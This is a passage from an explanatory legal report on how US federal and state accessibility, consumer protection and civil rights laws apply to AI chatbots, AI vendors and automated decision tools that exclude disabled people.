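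The largest current example is the Justice Department's suit against the ride-hailing company Lyft, filed in California on November 9, 2026. The Justice Department (2026) is seeking $53 million for disabled riders, a civil penalty, and new policies and training for drivers. It alleges that Lyft and its drivers routinely refused passengers with service dogs or folding wheelchairs, charged some of them cancellation fees, and denied the front seat to riders who needed it. Lyft disagrees with the allegations (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lyft lawsuit*).

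The suit concerns refused rides, so it does not test whether the Lyft app is accessible. It also will not settle whether Title III requires physical premises, because Title III has a separate section for private companies whose main business is transporting people, and that section does not require a "place". An AI company could be sued under that section only if it also ran something like a taxi service.

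The suit does show what the government can demand when it chooses to act. The money would go to riders who complained to Lyft or to the DOJ, which gives users of inaccessible AI products a practical reason to complain in writing even if they do not plan to sue. The DOJ has also used Title III against online-only services, reaching settlements over website accessibility with the grocery delivery company Peapod in 2014 and the online course provider edX in 2015. Neither case went to trial, but both suggest the department could pursue an AI company if its leaders wanted to.

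### A law that puts the duty on makers

The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act of 2010 requires companies that make or provide certain communications products to ensure that disabled people can use them, unless this would take unreasonable effort or expense. Unlike the duty under the Americans with Disabilities Act, this duty applies to the product itself, so it does not matter whether the company has premises or which customer was excluded.

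The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the act, and its rules also require companies to consider accessibility during design, keep records of their efforts to consult disabled people, and certify each year that they are keeping those records. A user who finds a barrier can ask the FCC for help and then file a complaint, which the agency generally has to resolve within 180 days. The user does not need a lawyer or proof that they plan to return. If hundreds of shops license a chat window from one developer, this process would be a much better fit than suing the shops.

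The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act covers only a few services, chiefly internet calling, video conferencing and electronic messaging. It defines electronic messaging as text messages "between individuals". In its 2011 order applying the act, the FCC interpreted this to exclude exchanges between a person and a machine. A conversation with a chatbot therefore falls outside the act, even if the chatbot's interface looks like a messaging app.

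The Twenty-First Century Communications and Video Accessibility Act may cover some features of products that contain AI. If an AI app lets its users message one another, that feature could count as electronic messaging, although the FCC can waive the accessibility requirement for products designed mainly for something else. A phone maker that turned its AI assistant into the main way to send a text would probably have to make that function accessible. It is less clear whether the act covers a shop's chat window that hands the customer over to a human employee. Two individuals are then exchanging messages, so the act might cover that conversation but not the one with the bot, even though both take place in the same window and use the same unlabeled "send" button.

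## Rules that reach AI vendors through public bodies and federal funding

Many AI developers sell to cities, universities, hospitals and federal agencies, which must make their services accessible to disabled people. These customers can pass that duty on to the developer by contract.

### A city's benefits chatbot

Suppose a city of 200,000 people licenses an AI chatbot to answer questions about rent assistance. The vendor hosts it, and the city adds it to its website with a line of code. A blind resident asks the chatbot whether she qualifies, but her screen reader does not read out the reply.

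Title II of the ADA forbids state and local governments from excluding people from their services because of disability. The Department of Justice's *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2024) adds a technical standard to this general duty by requiring these governments' web content and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA. The rule covers content that a government provides "directly or through contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a city is responsible for its chatbot even if a vendor wrote all the code.

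David LoPresti, a consultant whose firm sells accessibility audits, explains in *Is your AI chatbot covered by the ADA Title II web rule?* (2026) how the rule applies to products that vendors supply to governments. In its commentary on the rule, the DOJ gave the example of a parking app that an outside company built for a city. The city must make sure disabled people can use the app, because the city chose it as a way for the public to pay. The DOJ also told governments to select products that meet the rule's standard, since they cannot delegate their ADA obligations.

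Title II of the Americans with Disabilities Act places no duty on a vendor that supplies a city's chatbot. A resident who can't use the chatbot because of a disability would sue the city, which can make the vendor repair it only if their contract allows that.

### From the rule to the contract

LoPresti proposes four clauses for such a contract:

1. The chatbot must meet WCAG 2.1 Level AA on the city's own page, and in its app if it has one.
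2. The vendor accepts that it supplies the chatbot under an arrangement with the city, and will not claim the rule's exception for third-party content.
3. The vendor must repair the chatbot itself. It may offer a separate accessible version or a phone line only if the city accepts in writing that a technical or legal limitation prevents the repair.
4. The vendor must give the city the cost and technical information it needs to decide whether a repair would be an undue burden.

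The first clause specifies the city's page because WCAG conformance applies to whole pages. If the chat panel traps keyboard focus, a resident who does not use a mouse cannot reach the rest of the page, so the page fails even if the panel passed on the vendor's demonstration site. The fourth clause is necessary because the rule requires the head of the city government or a designee, not the vendor, to decide what is too burdensome and explain the decision in writing.

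None of the four clauses deals specifically with updates, which have repeatedly broken accessibility features in chat products. The city should also require the vendor to test each release with a screen reader and repair failures by a fixed date. Otherwise, the product could meet the standard at purchase and fail it a month later.

A single city may not have enough bargaining power to get these terms. Accessibility specialist Sheri Byrne-Haber's *Accessibility Game Theory* (2026) treats the purchase of inaccessible products as a strategic problem, in which each party's best move depends on what the others do. A vendor might refuse one city, but it would find it harder to refuse 300 cities with the same legal deadline, and one repair would satisfy them all. That is the main advantage of this route over suing shops one at a time.

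### Whom the two rules cover

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) adopted a nearly identical rule in May 2024 under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which bans disability discrimination by recipients of federal money. The rule covers recipients of HHS funding, including private hospitals, small clinics, social service providers and universities. It therefore applies to many private organizations that Title II does not cover, such as a hospital that licenses an AI symptom checker. Some organizations, such as a county health department with an HHS grant, are subject to both rules.

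Both agencies delayed their deadlines by a year in 2026.

| Rule | Who must comply | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ, ADA Title II | Governments serving 50,000 people or more | April 24, 2026 | April 26, 2027 |
| DOJ, ADA Title II | Smaller governments and special districts | April 26, 2027 | April 26, 2028 |
| HHS, Section 504 | Recipients with 15 or more employees | May 11, 2026 | May 11, 2027 |
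| HHS, Section 504 | Recipients with fewer than 15 employees | May 10, 2027 | May 10, 2028 |

Each rule has five exceptions: archived web content, certain older documents, content that unaffiliated third parties post, password-protected documents about an individual, and older social media posts. The third-party exception would apply to a resident's comment on a city web page, but not to a chatbot that the city licenses. In its commentary in eCFR's *Appendix D to Part 35*, the DOJ explains that the exception for older documents does not apply to documents people currently use to apply for a service. If the chatbot sends the resident to a ten-year-old PDF application for rent assistance, the PDF must be accessible too.

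A city can also refuse a change that would fundamentally alter its service or impose an undue burden. It may be excused for a failure whose effect is so small that disabled people still get the same information with similar speed, privacy and ease. According to LoPresti, the DOJ wrote in its commentary that a government cannot use this excuse if disabled people are unable to use a page's chat function.

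### Whether a chatbot's answers count as web content

The rules define web content as the information and sensory experience that software such as a browser presents to the user, including text, images, controls and the code behind them. The chat window clearly fits this definition. LoPresti considers the generated answers a harder question because neither rule mentions chatbots or addresses text that software produces while the user waits. He found no court decision or settlement that applies either rule to an AI assistant.

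There is a good argument that the rule covers the answers, because they are text that a browser presents to the user and the definition does not depend on who or what wrote them. The Department of Justice wrote in *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) that governments were using generative AI to produce content "that would be covered by the 2024 final rule". That sentence appears in the reasons for the extension and probably refers to documents and web pages, so it is weak authority on live answers.

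WCAG does not allow instructions that depend only on features such as color or position. If a chatbot's answers count as web content, telling a resident to press "the green button" puts the city in breach. Generating a chart without a text description would do the same. But a wrong or confusing answer would not usually break any Level AA criterion.

Even if the city's chatbot meets every WCAG criterion, Title II separately requires effective communication with people who cannot use it. That duty would also protect a caller whom the city's AI phone agent cannot understand, although the WCAG requirement does not cover ordinary phone calls because they are neither web pages nor apps.

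### Why the agencies delayed the rules

Each extension took effect four days before the first deadline, and neither agency asked for public comment beforehand. The Department of Justice wrote that it had overestimated the staff and technology available to governments. It had set the dates in 2024 partly because it saw better tools for making content accessible, but it later concluded that generative AI "does not yet reliably automate the remediation of inaccessible content at scale", so employees would have to do more of the work by hand. A member of Congress had raised the same concern about science and mathematics materials.

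The department also worried that governments were exposing themselves to more lawsuits by publishing AI-generated content that might be inaccessible. It warned that foreign interests might fund suits to disrupt American governments, but it cited no accessibility case in which this had happened.

HHS's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) relied on reports from cities, counties and health centers. Some health centers had trouble making documents accessible or letting people navigate their sites by keyboard, and would need outside vendors whose timetables were uncertain. Only 18 counties responded to a National Association of Counties survey of its members. They thought the DOJ's cost estimates were accurate or too high, but the costs still exceeded their budgets. They also doubted they could get their contractors to meet the standard. The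 National League of Cities reported that one city of about 275,000 people would need 1,300 staff hours. That is less than eight months of full-time work for one person, which seems modest for a city of that size.

Most of these problems concern large collections of existing pages and documents, so they are a poor reason to delay the standard for a newly purchased chatbot, which has no such backlog.

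The Department of Justice estimated that the delay would save governments $2.8 billion over ten years in present value. It said it could not quantify the effect on benefits, so its savings figure leaves out what disabled people lose during the extra year. In 2024, it estimated that the rule, on the same longer timetable, would bring average annual benefits of about $4.5 billion, against costs of $3.2 billion.

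The standard could still change before the new deadlines. LFLegal's *Title II Action Needed* (2026) reported that the DOJ signaled in September 2025 that it might reconsider parts of the rule to make them "less costly". Both agencies now plan further rulemaking on the substance of their rules. If they propose no changes and see no reason for another delay, they expect to apply the rules on the new dates. Existing duties continue in the meantime. For example, HHS expects state agencies to make sure that disabled people can apply for Medicaid and other benefits online.

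### The dispute over the delay

The National Federation of the Blind's *Comments in response to the Interim Final Rule* (2026) argued that the standard, WCAG 2.1, dates from 2018 and that governments had known about it since at least 2023, when the DOJ proposed adopting it. Governments that could not comply already had the undue burden defense. The federation also argued that the delay would lead to more inaccessible new content, and that making content accessible from the start costs far less than repairing it later.

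Its answer on lawsuits is convincing because disabled people can already sue under Title II, and during the delay they will continue to do so without the rule's clear standard and exceptions, which also help defendants. The delay still gives governments some relief, because a plaintiff can more easily prove a breach of a specific criterion than a failure to communicate effectively.

The federation had less support for its claim that accessibility tools are simple and inexpensive. The coding agents that Huq and colleagues tested could not build a fully accessible website, even with instructions. That result supports the DOJ's view of automated repair, but it also means that governments using AI to build websites are likely to add to their backlog during the extra year.

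Other disability organizations and members of Congress opposed the delay. The Autistic Self Advocacy Network's *ASAN Opposes the Department of Justice's Delay to Digital Accessibility* (2026) expressed "strong opposition" to it. A letter published by Senator Murray's office (2026) objected to both extensions and called the standards essential to voting, education and other civic functions.

The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses and small governments within the federal government, supported the extension and asked the DOJ to withdraw the rule. It reported that some small governments were taking down useful material or whole websites because of the cost and the risk of lawsuits, but its summary gives no figures. The office also argued that Congress had not clearly authorized the rule. The ADA directs the attorney general to issue regulations under Title II, so the dispute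 is over whether that instruction covers detailed web standards.

If the DOJ keeps the rule, the office wants it to exempt governments serving fewer than 10,000 people. The National League of Cities made the same request and counted more than 16,000 municipalities of that size. A vendor that sold only to small towns would then face little pressure from the rule. The cities and the counties also asked for a set period to fix a problem before a government is in violation. If one update removed a chatbot's labels and another restored them, that period could start again the next time the labels were lost.

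On May 21, 2026, the National Federation of the Blind sued both agencies in federal court in Maryland. Jenkins and Vu (2026), lawyers at Seyfarth Shaw, report that the federation accuses the agencies of skipping public comment without good cause and failing to consider the harm seriously. Its members said they could not complete unemployment applications, enroll in classes or use telehealth services. The federation wants the court to restore the original deadlines, which would immediately put larger governments in breach if they had not prepared. It has asked for judgment without a trial, and the case was still pending on November 10, 2026, according to Accessibility.com's *Title II Accessibility*.

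### Federal purchases and conformance reports

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act applies to federal agencies and does not depend on the delayed rules. When an agency buys, builds or uses information technology, it must give disabled employees and members of the public access comparable to everyone else's, unless this would be an undue burden. If no product on the market fully meets the standards, the agency must buy the one that best meets them while serving the agency's needs. An agency can therefore lawfully buy an AI assistant with known barriers if every competing product meets the standards less well.

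The Section 508 standards use WCAG 2.0, published in 2008. WCAG 2.1 added a criterion on status messages, which requires a page's code to let a screen reader announce certain changes without the user having to search for them. A chat reply that a screen reader doesn't announce is more likely to violate this criterion than any other. Because the Section 508 standards don't include it, a federal agency objecting to the same fault would have to rely on a more general Section 508 requirement that people can use a product without vision.

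Agencies usually ask vendors for an accessibility conformance report. The vendor fills in a standard template, marking whether the product supports each criterion fully, partially or not at all, with an explanation. Cities and universities use these reports too, and Accessibility.com advises public bodies to request them. Vendors generally write the reports themselves, and no government body certifies them.

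The explanations are often more useful than the ratings. When Leporini and colleagues tested Gemini, it announced only that it had responded. A product that does this would probably still satisfy the criterion on status messages, and only a detailed explanation or the buyer's own test would reveal that blind users have to search for the response. Google's 2025 report on Gemini at least identifies its testing methods. A buyer should be wary of a report that describes no testing with assistive technology.

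Federal agencies have not enforced the standards well on themselves. In the General Services Administration's first government-wide assessment, which covered 2023, agencies reported that fewer than 30% of their most-viewed web pages, documents and videos fully conformed. That content was mostly not AI products, but the figure suggests that many agencies do not check carefully what they buy or publish. A person shut out by an inaccessible product can complain to the agency and sue it, but cannot sue the vendor under Section 508.

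### Private customers and false reports

These rules do not reach a developer that sells only to private customers without the relevant federal funding. The 2026 extension "does not change current legal obligations" for private businesses open to the public, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Extends Title II ADA Web Accessibility Rule Compliance Deadlines* (2026). A public university that licenses an AI assistant for its students must make sure that a blind student can use it, but neither web rule applies to a subscription the student buys personally.

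Private users may still benefit, because a developer that makes its chat window accessible for a university will often use the same code for everyone. But the developer could also build a separate version for public customers, and neither rule prevents this.

The FTC could treat false entries in a conformance report as deceptive, as it did accessiBe's claims about its widget. A vendor that knowingly gave a federal agency a false report to win a contract might also face a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and share in the money recovered.

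The city in the example could make the conformance report part of its contract, so that a false entry would be a breach. Vendors can reduce that risk by marking many criteria as "partially supported", a rating that is harder to disprove. The city should therefore ask for an explanation of each partial rating and test the most important tasks itself, such as using a screen reader to ask about rent assistance and find the answer.

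## State consumer protection and civil rights statutes

A blind person who buys an AI assistant herself gains little from the rules for public bodies and cannot sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, but state law may let her sue the company for damages. Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive acts and practices (UDAP), and most let both consumers and the attorney general sue. Many states also ban disability discrimination by businesses, and the ADA leaves stricter state laws in place. According to LFLegal's *United States*, plaintiffs file most web accessibility suits in states that allow damages, and New York, California and Florida have the most suits.

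### Building a consumer claim on a breach of disability law

Some UDAP statutes treat a breach of another law as an unfair or unlawful practice, which lawyers call borrowing. A legislature can also write this link into the other law. Babwah Brennen and colleagues cite a 2024 Illinois law on credit scoring that makes certain uses of a borrower's race or ZIP code a breach of the state's UDAP statute. No state appears to have done this for inaccessible software, so a disabled plaintiff has to rely on the general wording of UDAP statutes.

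California's Unfair Competition Law has the broadest wording. It bans any "unlawful" business practice, and courts let plaintiffs base claims on violations of almost any state or federal law, including the ADA. If a clothing chain with stores in California has a chat window that a blind customer's screen reader cannot read, the chain is probably violating the ADA, and that violation would also break the California law.

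Since 2004, however, a private plaintiff must also have lost money or property because of the practice. A customer who missed the deadline to return a coat because the only way to return it was through a chat window she couldn't use has lost the price of the coat, but one who only wanted to know when the store opened has lost nothing and has no claim. A plaintiff who wins can get only a court order and restitution, meaning the money the company took from her.

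The Unfair Competition Law is more useful to public lawyers because the attorney general, district attorneys and some city attorneys can sue without showing that anyone lost money. They can ask for up to $2,500 for each violation, and up to $2,500 more if the violation was against a disabled person.

In Massachusetts, the UDAP statute is chapter 93A. A regulation under it makes it unfair or deceptive to break laws meant to protect the public's health, safety or welfare. The subscriber whose AI assistant lost its button labels in an update would have to get through four steps:

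1. **A breach of disability law.** The state's public accommodations statute bans discrimination against disabled customers. Whether it covers a business with no premises is uncertain, although the First Circuit's reading of the ADA in *Carparts* would help her.
2. **Unfair or deceptive conduct.** The state's highest court held in *Klairmont v. Gainsboro Restaurant* (2013) that breaking another law is not enough by itself. The conduct must also be unfair or deceptive.
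3. **An injury.** Massachusetts dropped the requirement of lost money or property in 1979, but a plaintiff still needs some harm separate from the violation. The months she paid for an app she could not use should count.
4. **A demand letter.** She usually has to write to the company 30 days before she sues.

If she wins, she gets her actual damages or $25, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. A court can double or triple the damages if the company knowingly broke the law. Six months at $20 a month comes to $120, or $360 if tripled, so few people would sue alone. A class action would make more sense, but the company's terms may prohibit one.

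No court appears to have used either statute to hold a company liable for an inaccessible website, app or AI product based on a violation of disability law. This is probably because plaintiffs in both states can sue directly under civil rights law, and in California they can recover much more money that way.

### The Unruh Act's $4,000 minimum

California's Unruh Civil Rights Act of 1959 covers "all business establishments of every kind whatsoever", a phrase the legislature meant to be read broadly, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights at Business Establishments* (2025). The state tied the act to federal law in 1992, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *California Court of Appeal Narrows Reach of ADA*. Since then, any violation of a person's ADA rights has also violated the Unruh Act, under a clause reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 51*.

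The next section of the code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 52*, allows up to three times the plaintiff's actual damages, with a minimum of $4,000 for each offense, plus attorney's fees. The plaintiff does not need to have lost anything. According to the notes to the state's jury instructions, in Justia's *CACI No. 3067. Unruh Civil Rights Act*, judges should raise any verdict below the minimum.

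The customer who only wanted the store's opening hours therefore has no claim under the Unfair Competition Law but could collect $4,000 under the Unruh Act. If 500 blind Californians had the same trouble with the chain's chat window, the company would owe at least $2 million before legal fees, twice what accessiBe paid to settle with the FTC.

Disabled people's advocates think the Unruh Act's minimum damages make it effective. In the California Supreme Court's *Brennon B. v. Superior Court* (2022), a disabled student and his supporters argued that the damages and fees encourage disabled people to assert their rights, deter discrimination and give lawyers a reason to take cases. The court nevertheless held that a public school district is not a business establishment under the Act. A city's benefits chatbot probably falls outside the Act for the same reason.

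### Online-only businesses in California

Despite its broad wording, the Unruh Act does not solve the problem of businesses without premises, because of how plaintiffs have to prove discrimination. The leading case is the California Court of Appeal's *Martinez v. Cot'n Wash, Inc.* (2022).

Abelardo Martinez, who was blind, could not fully use the website of a company that sold its products only online. In August 2020, his lawyer sent the company a letter that identified no particular barrier. The company replied that its site met WCAG 2.1 and asked what the problem was. The lawyer then sent a settlement demand and an audit of four pages made with WAVE, an automated checker. The company questioned what the audit meant and said it had hired a consultant. Martinez sued on August 31, less than three weeks after the first letter.

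An Unruh plaintiff can win by proving either an ADA violation or intentional discrimination. Martinez lost on both. The court held that Title III of the ADA does not cover a retail website with no connection to a physical place. It acknowledged that accessible websites would serve the ADA's goals but left the change to Congress, which had known about the split among the courts for more than 20 years and had not acted. The judges gave little weight to DOJ court filings supporting a broader reading because the department had never issued a regulation.

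The court took its test for intent from *Koebke v. Bernardo Heights Country Club*, a 2005 California Supreme Court decision that requires "willful, affirmative misconduct". A neutral policy that happens to hurt disabled people does not meet that test. Martinez argued that the company showed its intent by ignoring his complaints. The court disagreed, reasoning that if the barrier does not prove intent, neither does failing to remove it.

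Another district of the Court of Appeal later reached the same result in *Martin v. THI E-Commerce*, which Ogletree Deakins called a significant step toward a reliable precedent for the state's trial courts.

The intent requirement is a serious obstacle for users of AI products, many of which come from California companies that serve the public only online. A blind subscriber could repeatedly report an unlabeled button and still have no proof of intent. A voice assistant that handles every caller the same way is neutral on its face, even if it cannot understand people who stutter. An internal message rejecting a repair in order to keep disabled customers away would probably prove intent, but companies rarely put such motives in writing.

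The $4,000 minimum therefore protects customers of businesses with stores, restaurants or hotels, whose chatbots fall under the ADA. The California Disabled Persons Act is less demanding about intent, and Disability World's *United States* puts its minimum at $1,000 per violation. Blind customers relied partly on it when they sued Target, which settled in 2008. But Target had stores, and the statute concerns access to public places, so it may not apply to an online-only developer.

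### New York and New Jersey

New York has no equivalent of the $4,000 minimum, but its laws are easier to apply to an online company. New York City's Human Rights Law covers any "place or provider of public accommodation". The word "provider" helps a blind plaintiff avoid the argument over premises on which Martinez lost. The city also requires courts to interpret its law liberally, bans unjustified practices that have a worse effect on disabled people, and allows punitive damages. The state's Human Rights Law is less certain to cover online-only businesses because it refers to places.

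Disability World estimates that plaintiffs who win accessibility cases under the city law typically receive $5,000 to $50,000, but it cites no cases. Most website suits settle before a court awards anything, so the figure matters mainly in negotiations.

Federal judges in New York who dismiss an ADA claim often leave the state and city claims to state courts. This helps explain why plaintiffs have moved to state courts as federal judges have become stricter. The blind subscriber to an AI assistant would probably do better under New York City's law than under the ADA or California law if she lived in the city or used the product there.

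| Statute | Is proof of intent necessary? | Does it cover an online-only AI company? | Money for the plaintiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Unruh Act | Yes, unless there is an ADA violation | Yes, but only for intentional discrimination | At least $4,000 per offense |
| New York State Human Rights Law | No | Unsettled | Compensation, with no minimum |
| New York City Human Rights Law | No | Probably yes | Compensation and punitive damages |
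| New Jersey Law Against Discrimination | No | Unsettled | Compensation and punitive damages |

New York's UDAP statute covered only deceptive practices until February 2026, when the attorney general gained the power to act against unfair and abusive ones too, under an unfairness test close to the FTC's. Consumers can still sue only over deception, so the pharmacy customer who stutters would need the attorney general to bring an unfairness case.

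### What attorneys general have said about AI

Four states have issued statements that their existing laws apply to AI. These statements show companies how each state's enforcers read the statutes, but they do not change the law or bind courts.

Massachusetts was the first state to issue guidance, in April 2024. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* says that developers, suppliers and users of AI may not discriminate on the basis of a "legally protected characteristic". In Massachusetts this includes disability, although the advisory does not use that word. The advisory adds that a breach of the state's anti-discrimination law may also violate chapter 93A.

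Several of the advisory's other points would help disabled consumers more because they do not depend on discrimination law. The office considers it unfair or deceptive to supply an AI system that is "defective, unusable, or impractical for the purpose advertised", or one that works in testing but is not robust enough for the real world. A voice assistant that its developer tested only on typical speakers fits the latter description. A customer with cerebral palsy could argue that the product was unfit for its ordinary purpose, without showing that the company was a public accommodation. The company would answer that the product works for most buyers, and no court appears to have decided whether that is enough.

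Oregon followed in December 2024. *What you should know about how Oregon's laws may affect your company's* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2024) mentions disability only in its list of traits that the Oregon Equality Act protects. Its most useful point for disabled people is that Oregon's Unlawful Trade Practices Act requires a seller to disclose any known material defect when it delivers a product. The department applied this duty to AI that regularly produces false information, but it could also cover accessibility defects.

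Suppose a company learns from its bug tracker that an update has stopped screen readers from reading replies, but keeps selling annual subscriptions without telling anyone. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to argue that the silence misled buyers. In Oregon, a buyer could rely on the duty to disclose. She would have to show that the fault was material and that she lost money, and the company would argue that most buyers do not use a screen reader. Because the duty depends on what the company knows, written reports of barriers from users would make such a case easier to prove.

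The department also wrote that a developer may be liable to "downstream consumers" even if it made no statement to them directly. That could matter to people who use a shop's chatbot but have never dealt with its developer.

California's attorney general issued an advisory in January 2025 that points AI companies to the Unfair Competition Law and the Unruh Act, among other statutes. After *Martinez*, the Unruh Act protects online-only users less than its inclusion in the advisory might suggest.

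The New Jersey Division on Civil Rights' *Guidance on Algorithmic Discrimination and the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination* (2025), issued the same month, is the most detailed on disability. It covers employers, landlords, lenders and places of public accommodation, and explains that a business may have to provide a reasonable accommodation if an automated tool is "inaccessible to individuals with disabilities". Examples include a typing test that cannot measure typing on a non-traditional keyboard, and software that flags unusual breaks and so penalizes an employee who is allowed extra breaks because of a disability.

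The division also considers a business liable for a discriminatory tool even if another company built it and the business does not understand how it works. The division says liability does not require intent, quoting the state's highest court, which wrote in 1993 that the Law Against Discrimination "is not a fault- or intent-based statute". A New Jersey shop with an inaccessible chatbot could not use the defense that succeeded in *Martinez*, that its software treats everyone alike.

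The guidance mainly covers automated decisions and has much less on products that consumers use directly. It also does not clearly make the developer liable, because the duties it describes fall on the employer, landlord or shop.

### The Earnest settlement

The Massachusetts attorney general has since used chapter 93A against a company over its AI. On July 10, 2025, the office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The case concerned race and immigration status, not disability, but it shows how the state builds a consumer protection case about software.

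Earnest used models to score loan applications. The state's allegations appear in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the court filing that records the settlement:

- **A biased variable.** Until September 2017, the model for refinancing student loans counted the average default rate at the applicant's college. This made it more likely to penalize Black and Hispanic applicants than white ones.
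- **Automatic rejection.** Until June 2023, the company rejected applicants who did not have at least a green card, without considering whether they could repay.
- **Wrong explanations.** Federal law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a rejection. Earnest's employees chose from a menu, and if the real reason was missing, they picked another.
- **No testing.** Earnest did not test its models for disparate impact. Its own policy required a certificate that each new lending criterion complied with fair lending rules, but the compliance officer never received one.

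For the first three, the state relied on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, alleging that each breach of that federal law also breached chapter 93A. That would not work directly for a disabled applicant, because the Act does not list disability among its protected traits, so the state would have to rely on a different law.

The allegation about testing would apply more easily to inaccessible AI products. The state alleged that Earnest's failure to take reasonable measures against unfair lending was itself unfair or deceptive. It also argued that people who saw Earnest advertise its technology reasonably expected it to comply with the law. A similar argument could apply to a pharmacy that advertised an AI phone line it had not tested with disabled callers. But no court has ruled on this argument, and Earnest denied the allegations and settled to avoid litigation.

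The terms of the order against Earnest would suit an accessibility case too. Earnest must test its lending models every year and after certain events, including model updates. It must keep a list of its models with their test results, retain records of each decision for four years, and let employees report concerns about bias without repercussions. A similar order against the maker of a chat app could require a screen reader test after every update.

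The $2.5 million went to the state. The attorney general can spend it on payments to consumers, consumer aid or other public purposes, so the settlement did not guarantee the rejected applicants anything.

State attorneys general have obtained accessibility commitments from technology companies. New York's attorney general reached agreements with the travel websites Priceline and Ramada in 2004. In 2008, the Massachusetts attorney general and the National Federation of the Blind reached an agreement with Apple to make iTunes usable with screen readers. Neither Priceline's website nor iTunes was a physical place. The agreements settled no legal question, but they show that an attorney general can get a developer to fix a product once for all its users.

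### Notices that disabled people must be able to read

Some state privacy laws already contain an accessibility duty, requiring companies to give consumers a reasonably accessible explanation of how they use personal data. JD Supra (2023) compared the 11 state privacy laws that existed in August 2023.

| States | What must be accessible | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| California | Privacy policies, notices when collecting data, and notices about the right to opt out | California Privacy Protection Agency and the attorney general |
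| Colorado | All notices and communications to consumers under the privacy law | Attorney general and district attorneys |
| Connecticut, Indiana, Iowa, Montana, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas, Utah, Virginia | The privacy notice | Attorney general |

California and Colorado are the strictest because their regulations mention disability and cite WCAG for online notices. The other nine statutes require a "reasonably accessible" notice without defining the term, and a court could read it to mean only that the notice must be easy to find. More than 20 states now have comprehensive privacy laws, according to Babwah Brennen and colleagues, and many follow the same pattern.

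These duties apply to online-only businesses large enough for the privacy laws to cover. An AI company in California may therefore have to make its privacy policy work with a screen reader, even though neither the ADA nor the Unruh Act clearly requires the same of its chat window.

Laws on AI have begun to include the same requirement. Colorado's 2024 AI statute, as enacted, required companies to give notices about automated decisions in a format accessible to disabled consumers. California privacy regulations will require businesses to give an accessible notice before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending. Businesses already using it this way have until January 1, 2027 to comply. Such a notice at least lets a job applicant ask for an alternative before software scores her interview.

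JD Supra suggests that a breach of these privacy laws might support a UDAP claim, but that looks doubtful in several states. California's privacy statute, for example, bars private suits under other laws that are based on its provisions. Consumers can complain to the enforcers but usually cannot sue over an unreadable notice.

JD Supra warns that disabled customers could argue they are not bound by terms they were unable to read, including arbitration clauses. In a similar case, *National Federation of the Blind v. Container Store* (2018), the First Circuit held that blind customers had not agreed to arbitrate. They had joined a store's loyalty program through touch-screen devices they could not use without help, and nobody had told them about the terms. A blind subscriber to an AI assistant might use the same argument to stay in court and bring a class action if her screen reader could not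 reach the terms on the sign-up page.

LFLegal describes a 2022 Maryland law that requires school systems to buy digital tools that disabled students can use and sets civil penalties for vendors whose tools don't meet the accessibility standard. An AI tutoring company that sells to Maryland schools could therefore face a penalty that Title II of the ADA would not impose on it.

### Laws against abusive website suits

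Other states have passed laws to protect businesses from accessibility suits. Kansas enacted the Act Against Abusive Website Access Litigation in 2023, and Missouri's law on abusive website suits took effect in August 2026.

Under the Kansas law, a business that faces a website accessibility suit can sue the plaintiff or the plaintiff's law firm, and the attorney general can also sue on behalf of residents. The court decides whether the main purpose of the original suit was to collect a payment from a defendant that wanted to avoid legal costs. It can consider the business's size and how many similar suits the plaintiff or lawyer has filed. If the court finds the suit abusive, it can order the plaintiff or law firm to pay the business's legal fees and punitive damages of up to three times those fees.

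Under the law, the court also presumes that continuing the suit is abusive if the business tries in good faith to fix the barrier within 30 days of learning about it. The business loses this protection if the barrier is still there after 90 days.

California passed milder reforms in 2012 and 2015, including an extra filing fee for people who bring many suits. These reforms target claims about buildings, and Disability World reports that they do little to restrict suits over websites.

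The 30-day period gives a small shop a fair chance to repair its site instead of paying to settle a weak claim. But counting a plaintiff's earlier suits penalizes the repeat plaintiffs who do most of the enforcement. The law could also conflict with the ADA, which forbids retaliation against people who exercise their rights under it. No court appears to have decided whether a state can make someone pay for bringing a federal claim.

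The presumption suits an ordinary website better than an AI product that changes every few weeks, because the next update may undo a repair made within 30 days. A Kansas customer who continued her suit to get a lasting repair would risk having to pay the company's legal fees.

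## AI decisions that screen out disabled people

Software can keep a disabled person from getting a job, an apartment or a loan even when its interface is accessible. For example, it might give an applicant with cerebral palsy a low score for pace and fluency in a recorded interview. To win a legal claim, she has to find out that software scored her, show that her disability lowered the score, and identify a law that covers the decision.

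### How software marks disabled people down

Video interview products often work in stages. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), which concerns the hiring software company HireVue, describes speech recognition that transcribes a recording, a second AI system that interprets the text, and a third that scores the answers against the skills the job needs. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems performed ten times worse on deaf and hard of hearing speakers and got half the words wrong on average. Transcription errors affect both later stages, so these applicants can be scored on words they didn't say.

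Timed questions penalize people who need longer to take in a question or enter an answer. A blind applicant has to wait while a screen reader reads out every option, and someone with a tremor may need several attempts to hit the right box. Speed may matter for an emergency dispatcher, but a few extra seconds per question have little to do with most office work.

A resume screener can disadvantage disabled people even if it has no information about their health. If a woman stopped work for eight months of cancer treatment, software that has learned to rank unbroken careers higher will rank her lower because of the gap in her employment history. Lawyers call a feature like this gap a proxy, because it stands in for the disability.

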